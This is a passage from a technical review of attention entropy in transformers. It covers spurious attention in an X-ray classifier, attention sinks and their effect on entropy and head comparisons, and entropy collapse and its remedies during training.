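| Layer 7, head 2 | 2.97 | 19 | 0.094 | 2.00 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 2.88 | 18 | 0.346 | 6.18 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | 2.91 | 18 | 0.090 | 2.28 |

The three heads have nearly the same entropy, but head 10 in layer 8 stands out in peak weight and distance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi replace the usual distance with the average distance between attended patches, because the CLS token has no position to measure from. However, they interpret a high value as attention far from the centre.

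To locate the attention directly, they divided the average weight of the top-left 3 × 3 patches by that of the central 6 × 6, which they treated as the lungs. They called the head's behaviour spurious when this ratio exceeded 2, as it did in 123 of 200 X-rays. The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the rest. In a second collection of 200 X-rays, the ratio exceeded 2 in 158.

The ratio of 57.5 overstates how dominant the corner was. The nine corner patches had an average weight of 0.0164 in the 123 images, so together they held about 15% of the head's attention, roughly three times an even share. The ratio is large mainly because the central patches received very little attention. The peak weight of 0.346 comes from a single X-ray.

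Editing the images gave better evidence that the text attracts the head's attention. Covering the text with a grey square did not work, because the square itself drew attention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then used software to replace the corner with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99).

The effect on diagnosis is much less clear. Disabling the head in a classifier trained on X-rays changed 4.9% of predictions for the affected images and 5.2% for the others. Disabling all three low-entropy heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the network carry the same information about the text, so removing a few has no specific effect. The results are equally consistent with the text having little influence on the classifier's predictions. Disabling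 the other two heads doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because their low entropy doesn't show that they attend to the corner.

### Why a neglected input may still be used

An input that receives little attention in one layer may already have passed its information to another token in an earlier layer. A later head can use that information by attending to the other token. Luger and colleagues found an example in which a head attended to an "a" that carried information about Zambia.

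The input's own vector also continues through the residual stream. The classifier that Im and colleagues used takes both the CLS vector and the average of the final patch vectors, so every patch contributes to the classification, even one that no other token attended to in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to account for both routes. For each layer, the method averages the heads' attention matrices, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream and rescales each row to sum to 1. It then multiplies the resulting matrices of successive layers. Suppose that patch B gives all its attention to patch A in the first layer, while the CLS token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the CLS token gives all its attention to B. Patch A receives no attention from the CLS token in either layer, but its rollout score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

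Those factors of 0.5 come from the assumption that attention and the residual stream always matter equally. When Im and colleagues used rollout to rank patches, accuracy was 81.3%. This was the lowest accuracy among the four attention scores they tried, and 1.3 percentage points below that of last-layer incoming attention.

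## Attention sinks and what they do to entropy

Attention sinks are tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their content, and the entropy formula includes this attention like any other. A head can therefore look sharply focused when most of its attention goes to a sink. Whether that counts as focus depends on what sinks are for. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

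### [SEP] as a null choice in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the end-of-passage token, [SEP]. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens and contained [SEP] twice, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] about 1/64 of the total. Earlier layers put more of their attention on [CLS], and the last layers put more on full stops and commas.

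Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the current token. In one layer-8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead collected a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, queries from [SEP] should attend broadly over the passage, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens.

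They also calculated how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect. This fits the idea of a null choice, but the calculation covers only slight changes, so it cannot show what would happen if the token were removed.

### The first token in language models

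Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to process endless streams of text with causal language models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that Xiao's team kept only recent tokens in the model's memory. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Permanently keeping the first four tokens brought perplexity back down, so a token can be essential to the model even if it has almost no meaning.

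Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token's incoming attention exceeds 0.3. With their 64-token inputs and a causal mask, even attention would give the first token 0.07. The table shows the percentage of heads that pass this test for three kinds of input.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
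|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

A stricter threshold gives lower figures. With a threshold of 0.8, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These percentages of heads are easy to confuse with the share of attention that the first token receives. Barbero and colleagues report that this share is almost 80% in a typical prompt to the 405B model, but the count of heads alone would guarantee only 63%.

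### Why models form sinks

The most common explanation is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to put its attention somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the sink as a reservoir for this surplus. The best direct evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, and found that no sinks formed.

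Gu and colleagues also found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The key is shorter than other keys, which by itself would bring the scores closer to zero. The researchers compare the key to a bias, a fixed amount added to a score whatever the input, that holds attention on the first token while the token's small value vector adds little to the output.

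Results on unusual inputs support this comparison. Sinks still form in random text, so they don't depend on meaning. In the Mistral and LLaMA models, every copy of a repeated token gets the same internal vector as the first, and attention spreads over all the copies. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the copies distinct.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a change to one token can affect another by the final layer. The limit is the sum of the products of attention weights along every route between the two tokens, so placing weight on a sink lowers the limit.

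To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text token that serves as the sink. However, removing this token may disrupt a model in other ways. When they trained a small model with this token always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

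Sink tokens also tend to have massive activations, a few components of their internal vectors that are far larger than normal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these activations are connected to sinks in standard models. One or two early layers create the huge components. Before each later attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which shrinks the other components of these tokens' vectors to nearly zero. All tokens with massive activations then have almost the same key, and a head can learn to match its queries to that key.

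They then trained 7-billion-parameter models, changing one part of the design or training at a time, to test whether sinks depend on massive activations.

| Model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Rescaling replaced by a function of each component | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
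| Gate on each head, computed from the current token's vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Trained only on predictions from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second and third models kept their sinks with much smaller activations, and the last had enormous activations but few sinks, so neither requires the other. The gate multiplies a head's output by a number that can be close to zero. When heads could output almost nothing this way, the sinks nearly disappeared and perplexity stayed the same, which strongly supports the null-choice explanation.

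Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, explain why training would produce massive activations. During training, each query that attends to the sink adds to the gradient at that token, so the gradient there becomes large. Rescaling weakens it in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a very large vector protects the token. Chen and Yao tested this by further shrinking value vectors that were already small, which reduces the gradient passing through them. In models of 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, the sinks largely remained and the massive activations shrank.

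How text length affects sinks is still unsettled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and more common at longer lengths, as over-mixing predicts. In the larger models of Sun and colleagues, the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 42% at a maximum length of 256 tokens to 46% at 4,096. It fell sharply only when training excluded predictions from short contexts. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. If over-mixing were the main cause, training only on long contexts should not have removed most of the sinks.

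### Separating the sink from the rest of the row

If a sink is a null choice, its weight shows how idle a head is, and the remaining weights show what the head reads. Entropy combines the two, but a short calculation separates them. Let $s$ be the sink's weight. The content distribution is what remains after removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. If its weights are $c_j$, the corresponding weights in the original row are $(1-s)c_j$, and the entropy is

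$$H = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,c_j\,\big[\ln(1-s) + \ln c_j\big].$$

Because the $c_j$ sum to 1, this simplifies to

$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}, \qquad H_b(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s).$$

The first term is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. The second is the entropy of the content distribution multiplied by the share of attention that the content receives.

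Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.8 and the rest is spread evenly over 100 tokens. The split between the sink and the other tokens contributes 0.50 nats. The entropy among the other tokens is ln 100 = 4.61 nats, but it is multiplied by their total weight of 0.2, so it contributes only 0.92 nats. The total is 1.42 nats, the same as for attention spread evenly over about 4.1 tokens, even though the head spreads its remaining attention over 100. The sink changes other measures just as much.

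| Measure | Whole row | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, nats | 1.42 | 4.61 |
| Effective number from entropy | 4.1 | 100 |
| Effective number of order 2 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Peak weight | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.79 | 0 |

A strong sink also hides changes in how attention is spread over the content tokens. If the head in this example spread its content attention over 50 tokens instead of 100, the effective number for the whole row would fall only from 4.1 to 3.6. Raising the sink's weight from 0.80 to 0.823 would have the same effect, even if the spread over the content tokens stayed the same. In practice, the sink can change entropy a lot. LLaMA-8B's average entropy rises from 1.21 to 2.61 nats without the first token.

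A growing sink can raise or lower entropy. If a head attends to a single token and a sink then takes half its attention, entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats. As the sink's weight $s$ grows, entropy rises until $s = 1/(1+e^{H_{\text{content}}})$ and then falls, where $H_{\text{content}}$ is the entropy of the attention on the other tokens, renormalized to sum to 1. When that attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, entropy peaks at $s = 1/101$, so almost any sink lowers it.

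Removing the sink can even reverse which of two rows has the higher entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, compare a row with weights of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 and one with weights of 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005, where the first weight in each row is the sink's. The first row has the lower entropy, 0.23 nats against 0.70. Without the sink, it has the higher entropy, 0.69 against 0.008, because it divides its remaining attention equally while the other row gives nearly all of it to one token. Such reversals require different sink weights, because if two rows have the same $s$, the one with the higher entropy also has the higher content entropy.

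### Comparing heads with and without the sink

The same problem affects comparisons of which tokens two heads attend to. Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate it with three rows, each containing a sink and two other tokens.

| Row | Sink | Token a | Token b | Content distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2, 0.8 |

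Rows p and q divide their content attention identically but have different sink weights. Rows p and r have the same sink weight but opposite preferences between the two content tokens. On three standard measures, r is closer to p than q is when the sink is included, but q is closer when it is excluded. Closer means a higher cosine similarity or a lower value on the other two measures.

| Measure | p and q, with sink | p and r, with sink | p and q, without | p and r, without |
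|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Log-ratio distance | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

Both p and r have an entropy of 0.38 nats, so entropy cannot distinguish them. The entropy of q is 0.76 nats, which makes q look more spread out than either, although all three content distributions have the same entropy.

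Papamichalis and Ruane measured how often such reversals happen in nine language models and one vision transformer. They gave the language models 2,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded how later queries attended to the first 64 tokens, treating the first as the sink. They gave the vision transformer 2,048 photographs and treated the CLS token as the sink. They then averaged each head's rows into one, drew 50,000 random sets of three heads, and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. The table shows how often removing the sink changed the answer under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and how often average entropy and average content entropy moved in opposite directions from one layer to the next.

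| Model | Average sink weight | Comparisons that flip | Layer steps in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 17% | 9% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 31% | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 44% | 18% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 42% | 22% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 40% | 33% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 43% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 44% | 47% |
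| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 44% | 37% |

Excluding the sink flipped between 17% and 47% of comparisons across all three standard measures. Half would flip if the answers with and without the sink were unrelated. When entropy is plotted by depth for Llama-3.2-1B, the curves with and without the sink move in opposite directions at 7 of the 15 steps between layers. Sink weight also rises with model size in the Pythia models, so larger ones may appear more focused even if their attention to the other tokens is just as spread out.

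Some details of the method affect these figures. The weights are shares of the attention to the first 64 tokens, which held 48–71% of each row's total in the models Papamichalis and Ruane checked, so the sink's share of the full row is smaller. They also averaged the logarithms of the weights, which exaggerates a sink that many rows share and raised the sink's weight in Pythia-70M from 0.08 to 0.43. With ordinary averages, most of the flip rates were lower, but they still ranged from 18% to 45%. Some flips are probably near-ties, because 17% of comparisons changed in the vision transformer, where the CLS token had only 4% of the attention. Even so, the choice clearly matters in models with strong sinks.

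### The clustering of BERT's heads

Clark and colleagues grouped BERT's heads by the similarity of their attention. Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt this analysis with 512 passages of 128 tokens each. Of the 144 heads, 68 gave most of their attention to [SEP]. When the special tokens were included, one cluster closely matched this set of heads, with an overlap between 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 is an exact match.

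With [CLS] and [SEP] removed, the best overlap was 0.46 to 0.49. A single cluster containing every head would score 68/144 = 0.47, so the group was no longer recognisable. The two sets of clusters agreed no better than chance.

As expected, the group of heads defined by attention to [SEP] disappears when [SEP] is removed, but these heads also have no other attention pattern in common. A label such as "[SEP] head" therefore describes how often a head is inactive, and two heads with that label may attend to quite different words when they are active.

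### The log-ratio distance

Papamichalis and Ruane recommend a measure that the statistician John Aitchison introduced in 1982 for data made up of shares, such as the minerals in a rock. It compares the ratios between weights instead of the weights themselves:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\ln\frac{p_j}{g(p)} - \ln\frac{q_j}{g(q)}\right)^{2}} ,$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of a row's weights. The square of this distance splits exactly into a part that depends on the sink and a part that depends only on the content. For rows p and q, the whole distance of 1.10 comes from the sink. For p and r, the whole distance of 1.96 comes from the content.

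In softmax attention, the logarithm of each weight is the token's score minus a constant shared by the whole row. The log-ratio distance between two rows is therefore the straight-line distance between their scores after subtracting each row's average. Doubling every score doubles all the distances and keeps their order, but it can change the order of Jensen–Shannon divergences.

Removing the sink never flips the content part, but only because that part's formula already excludes the sink. Removing the sink can still flip the full distance, because the sink part grows without limit as the sink's weight approaches 1 and can outweigh any difference in content.

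Tiny weights are a more serious concern, because a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts the same as a fall from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-10}$, although the second could hardly affect a head's output. Weights below one millionth contributed less than 5% of the squared content distance in all ten models, but the rows had only 64 tokens in the language models and 197 in the vision transformer. Longer rows would contain many more tiny weights. A weight of exactly zero makes the distance undefined, so two rows can be compared only over tokens that both can attend to.

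Most of the benefit also seems to come from removing the sink, whichever distance is used afterwards. On content distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked pairs of heads almost exactly as the log-ratio distance did, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or higher. The two distances still gave different nearest neighbours for 13–27% of heads. When Papamichalis and Ruane used them to choose heads for pruning, neither was best for every model.

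The log-ratio approach also cannot replace entropy as a measure of concentration. A row with weights of 0.800, 0.199 and 0.001 is more concentrated than one with 0.780, 0.219 and 0.001, and its entropy is lower. But its log-ratio distance from a row of equal weights is slightly smaller, because the smallest weight affects that distance so strongly.

### When to keep the sink

The sink belongs in the entropy calculation when the question is about all of a head's attention, such as how often the head is idle or which words activate it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Removing the sink would hide the difference between these two states, and switching between them is most of what the head does.

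Removing the sink and renormalizing the remaining weights makes sense when the question is how a head divides attention among the other tokens, or whether two heads attend to the same ones. But a plain average over queries then counts idle queries as much as active ones. Suppose 90% of a head's queries give 0.99 of their attention to the sink and spread the rest evenly over 100 tokens, while the other 10% give all their attention to one non-sink token. The average content entropy is 4.14 nats, or 63 effective tokens, although the head attends to a single token whenever it is active. Weighting each query by $1-s$, where $s$ is its attention to the sink, gives 0.38 nats, or 1.5 effective tokens, which describes the head much better.

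Reporting both $s$ and content entropy avoids having to choose between measures. An entropy of 1.42 nats could come from the head with a sink of 0.8 and 100 other tokens, or a head with no sink that divides its attention evenly among about four tokens. The two values distinguish these heads, and the total entropy can be calculated from them using the identity. Since the identity applies to individual rows, a study that reports averages should average $H_b(s)$ and $(1-s)H_{\text{content}}$ separately. Papamichalis and Ruane also applied the identity to training checkpoints and found that much of the fall in entropy came from growing sinks.

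### Several sinks, or sinks that move

BERT has at least two sinks, and language models sometimes use full stops or line breaks as well as the first token. The identity still works if $s$ is the combined weight of all the sinks, with one extra term for how they share it:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{sinks}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}} .$$

If two sinks share the weight of 0.8 equally, the effective number rises from 4.1 to 7.2, although attention over the content tokens is unchanged. Removing only one sink gives 8.8, still far from the correct content value of 100. Removing only some of the sinks can therefore be almost as misleading as removing none. Papamichalis and Ruane compared removing the first token with removing the first four, and found that up to 21% of comparisons between heads reversed.

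The position of a sink depends on training. Barbero and colleagues found that models trained without a beginning-of-text token still developed a sink on whatever token came first. When Gu and colleagues let the first few tokens of each text attend to one another freely, sinks appeared among those tokens, not just on the first. In vision transformers, high-norm patches in uninformative parts of an image can play a similar role.

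A fixed list of sinks may miss some, so researchers sometimes identify sinks by their incoming attention instead. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total incoming attention exceeds a large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. In a single attention matrix, the average total is 1 and the maximum is the number of tokens, so no token could exceed that threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

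High attention alone also does not show that a token is a sink, since Su and colleagues point out that an important word may receive a lot of attention. A better test is whether the token keeps its share when the surrounding text changes. Even the first token can fail this test. In the repeated-token experiment, it lost its special status in three of the four models, so removing it from those rows would have accomplished nothing.

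### Newer attention designs

Some large models now include gates like the one Sun and colleagues tested. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which Qiu and colleagues added gates to a 15-billion-parameter model, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The similar figure of 46.0% in Sun and colleagues' experiment is a share of heads, not of attention.

A change of this size would substantially alter entropy even if the heads attended to the same content tokens. With content attention spread evenly over 100 tokens, lowering the sink's weight from 0.467 to 0.048 raises the effective number of tokens from 23 to 97, so the gated head would look about four times as broad. Because the gate acts after the softmax, the attention row would no longer show when the head is idle, so a study of such a model needs to report the gate's values alongside the entropy.

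Adding a gate doesn't guarantee this result. In models with only about 1 million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the large reduction, although changing the training objective alone removed nearly all of the sink. Researchers should therefore measure sinks in each model instead of inferring them from its design.

Sigmoid attention weights don't sum to 1, so they must be rescaled before their entropy has its standard meaning. Rescaling discards the total weight, which shows how active the head is, much as $1-s$ does for a softmax head with a sink. The total should therefore be reported alongside the entropy.

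Some recent models have no attention rows in most of their layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers update a fixed-size summary of the text instead of computing a weight for every earlier token. Attention entropy can be calculated only for the other 24, so an average over them describes about a quarter of the model's layers.

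## Falling attention entropy during training

A newly initialised transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so entropy normally falls somewhat during training. A fall to very low values is called entropy collapse. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) observed that entropy collapse tends to accompany unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or diverges. In a well-tuned vision transformer, entropy dipped sharply while the loss oscillated early in training. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

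### A lower limit on entropy

Zhai and colleagues proved that entropy can become very low only if the attention scores are large. Their limit depends on σ, the product of the spectral norms of $W_K W_Q^\top$ and $XX^\top$. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries, *X* holds the vectors of the *T* tokens, and a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can lengthen a vector. The scores in one row, taken as a vector, can't be longer than σ. Among all score vectors of that length, entropy is lowest when one score leads and the rest are tied. The gap is then $g = \sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}$, and

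$$H \ge \ln\!\big(1+(T-1)e^{-g}\big) + \frac{g\,(T-1)\,e^{-g}}{1+(T-1)e^{-g}} .$$

For 100 tokens, the limit falls quickly as σ grows.

| σ | Lowest possible entropy, nats | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |

A small σ guarantees spread-out attention, but attention can be either concentrated or spread out when σ is large. If every key matches a query equally well, the weights are even no matter how large the scores are.

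### The remedy and its results

Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix *W* with

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert W\rVert_2}\,W ,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. With the usual optimisers, a single update can increase the spectral norm of a wide matrix much more than that of a narrow one. Under σReparam, γ alone sets the norm, and the size of its updates doesn't depend on the matrix's width. Because γ can still grow, the model can still learn concentrated attention. Without γ, a vision transformer reached only 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.9% with it.

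Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually. The ordinary vision transformer diverged in seven of them. With σReparam, all eight runs converged and averaged 81.4% accuracy. Attention entropy stayed higher than in ordinary training but still fell steadily.

In translation, they trained each model three times and counted the runs that failed. DeepNorm is an earlier method for stabilising very deep transformers.

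| Failed runs out of 3, by layers in encoder and decoder | 6 | 18 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the deepest translation models, σReparam improved stability but lowered quality. At 100 layers, DeepNorm with σReparam scored 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while the one successful run of plain DeepNorm scored 29.2. Entropy collapse also occurred in speech recognition models under several settings, and σReparam let them train stably even without an adaptive optimiser. A language model with σReparam and no layer normalisation performed comparably to standard ones.

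Many recent language models instead normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them. *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) compared this method with σReparam and ordinary softmax in a small attention-only model over a wide range of learning rates. The average excess over the best loss was 2.30 with ordinary softmax. σReparam only reduced it to 2.18, while normalising the queries and keys reduced it to 1.14.

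### Does low entropy cause the instability?

Most of this evidence is correlational, but Zhai and colleagues also ran an intervention. While training a vision transformer, they abruptly divided all attention scores by a temperature of 0.1, which made them ten times larger. At epoch 10, during warmup, this drove entropy in the first layer nearly to zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower than without the change. When they varied the temperature at epoch 10, training became unstable below 0.15 but recovered above 0.16.

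They also tracked the largest curvature of the loss. In the unstable runs, but not in those that recovered, it exceeded the level at which the optimiser's steps are expected to overshoot.

Suddenly sharpening attention can therefore destabilise training. This is weaker evidence that low entropy itself causes the instability, because multiplying the scores by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to changes in the queries and keys. The success of σReparam doesn't isolate the effect of entropy either, because σReparam controls every linear layer in the model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the relationship between low entropy and instability is causal.

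Low entropy can also be harmless. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) found attention matrices with almost zero entropy in models that trained normally. In this "benign" collapse, each token attends almost entirely to itself. In "malignant" collapse, the attention matrix is also low-rank, meaning that its rows are close to combinations of a few patterns, and the model usually crashes. In the extreme case, all of a head's queries attend to the same token. Row entropy is close to 0 in both kinds of collapse.

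The two kinds of collapse also differ in the query–key matrix. The matrix's spectral norm suddenly jumped to around 200,000 in a failed vision transformer run, but levelled off at a moderate value in a successful one. Qi and colleagues measure how much of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values comes from the largest few. With 64 equal singular values, the top four would contribute about 6%. In malignant collapse, a few singular values dominate the sum.

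Hong and Lee attribute the instability to growth in the attention matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For *N* queries and *N* inputs, the norm rises from 1 when attention is even to $\sqrt{N}$ when every query attends to a single token. A matrix with a larger norm can pass larger gradients backwards. In a 1-billion-parameter language model, the norm rose as entropy fell, and the gradients then grew until the loss diverged.

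This can't be the full explanation, because a head whose tokens all attend to themselves also reaches $\sqrt{N}$. The difference is probably in how the gradients add up. If all $N$ queries attend to one token, its value vector receives gradients from all of them, whereas if each token attends to itself, each value vector receives gradients from only one query. Attention sinks also draw many queries to one token, and they are common in healthy language models, so a low-rank attention matrix is not enough to diagnose a failure.

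### Why gradient descent favours low entropy

Entropy may also fall because of how gradient descent trains a softmax-weighted sum, even if the task doesn't need concentrated attention. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a single sum

$$\beta = \sum_{j} s_j v_j , \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a),$$

in which the *p* scores $a_j$ and the *p* value vectors $v_j$ are all free to change. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\beta_*\cdot\beta})$, which falls as the output moves further in a fixed target direction $\beta_*$. Even weights over good value vectors could lower it just as well as a single large weight.

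Let $u_j = \beta_*\cdot v_j$ measure how far value vector *j* points in the target direction. With infinitely small training steps,

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = \gamma\,\lVert\beta_*\rVert^2\, s_j , \qquad \frac{da_j}{dt} = \gamma\, s_j\Big(u_j - \sum_l s_l u_l\Big),$$

where γ, unrelated to the γ in σReparam, is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. (The printed equations have an extra minus sign, which would make the loss rise.) By the second equation, an input gains score if its value vector is better than the weighted average. By the first, value vectors with more weight improve faster. If two inputs start with equal weights and *u* values of 0.2 and 0.1, the first gains score and the second loses it. Once the weights reach 0.8 and 0.2, the first value vector improves four times as fast as the second.

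The theorem assumes that all the scores start equal and all the $u_j$ start different. The inputs then keep their initial order, the gaps between the $u_j$ grow, and all the weight eventually goes to the input that started with the best value vector. Entropy therefore approaches 0. If $s_0$ is the leading weight and δ the smallest initial gap between any two $u_j$, every other weight satisfies

$$\frac{s_j}{s_0} \le \frac{1}{1+\frac{\delta}{p}\int_0^t \gamma\,dt'} .$$

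The integral grows only like the logarithm of training time. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.1, it would have to reach 1,000 before the formula guaranteed that the leading weight was twice any other. The weights may separate much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a collapse within a realistic training run.

The loss function also matters. With squared error, the integral stays finite and the weights generally separate only partway. The effect was also weaker when the target was a probability distribution, which is arguably closer to predicting the next word. Real attention also differs from the model in that its scores come from query and key matrices shared across all texts, and each value vector serves many queries. The theorem gives a reason to expect falling entropy in healthy models, but not a way to predict how far it will fall.

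Some experiments suggest that the effect carries over. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models matched in settings and compute, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The softmax heads gave a larger share of their weight to the top-scoring token. Varre and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts in which every token revealed the correct class, so that any attention pattern would work. Changing one token could easily reverse the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head, as would be expected if the model relied on very few tokens. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers.

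In a language model of ordinary size, attention entropy may stop falling early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) measured checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on the same ten passages of 1,024 tokens and found that entropy fell only in about the first 2% of training, with no visible slow drift towards zero afterwards.

### How much of the fall comes from sinks

In five Pythia models, Papamichalis and Ruane tried to separate the growth of attention sinks from sharper selection among the other tokens. They predicted that entropy would fall while the content distribution's log-ratio distance from an even spread stayed roughly constant. They recorded this prediction in their code repository before running the test, but not in an outside registry.

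The prediction failed. That distance changed by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest models and by 42% in the largest. It stayed roughly constant only in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it changed by 16%.

Papamichalis and Ruane then used the entropy identity in an exploratory analysis of the drop in entropy from the first checkpoint to the one with the lowest entropy. They calculated the share of the drop not due to a fall in content entropy as $1-\Delta H_{\text{content}}/\Delta H$.

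| Model | Fall in entropy, nats | Fall in content entropy, nats (approximate) | Share not due to content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.78 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.55 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Pythia-410M | 2.11 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.58 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.01 | 0.4 | 79% |

The results differ partly because the log-ratio distance is sensitive to tiny weights. This makes content entropy a reasonable measure for the question, but Papamichalis and Ruane turned to it only after their planned measure had failed. The shares also come from a single model family and don't rise consistently with size, so they need testing on other models.

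If anything, the formula understates the effect of sinks, because it counts the full fall in content entropy even though content entropy contributes to the total only in proportion to the weight outside the sink. Suppose a sink's weight grows from 0 to 0.5 while content entropy falls from 4 to 3 nats. Total entropy then falls from 4 to 2.19 nats, and under the formula, 45% of that fall is not due to content entropy. If the fall in content entropy is instead multiplied by the average weight outside the sink, 0.75, that share rises to 59%.

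These results are from models that trained successfully. Entropy in Pythia-410M fell sharply, from 3.63 to 1.52 nats, but stayed far above the near-zero values that Zhai and colleagues linked to training divergence.

### Steering entropy with a penalty

Researchers have also tried to control entropy by adding a penalty to the training loss. They disagree about whether the penalty should raise or lower entropy, partly because they work on different problems.

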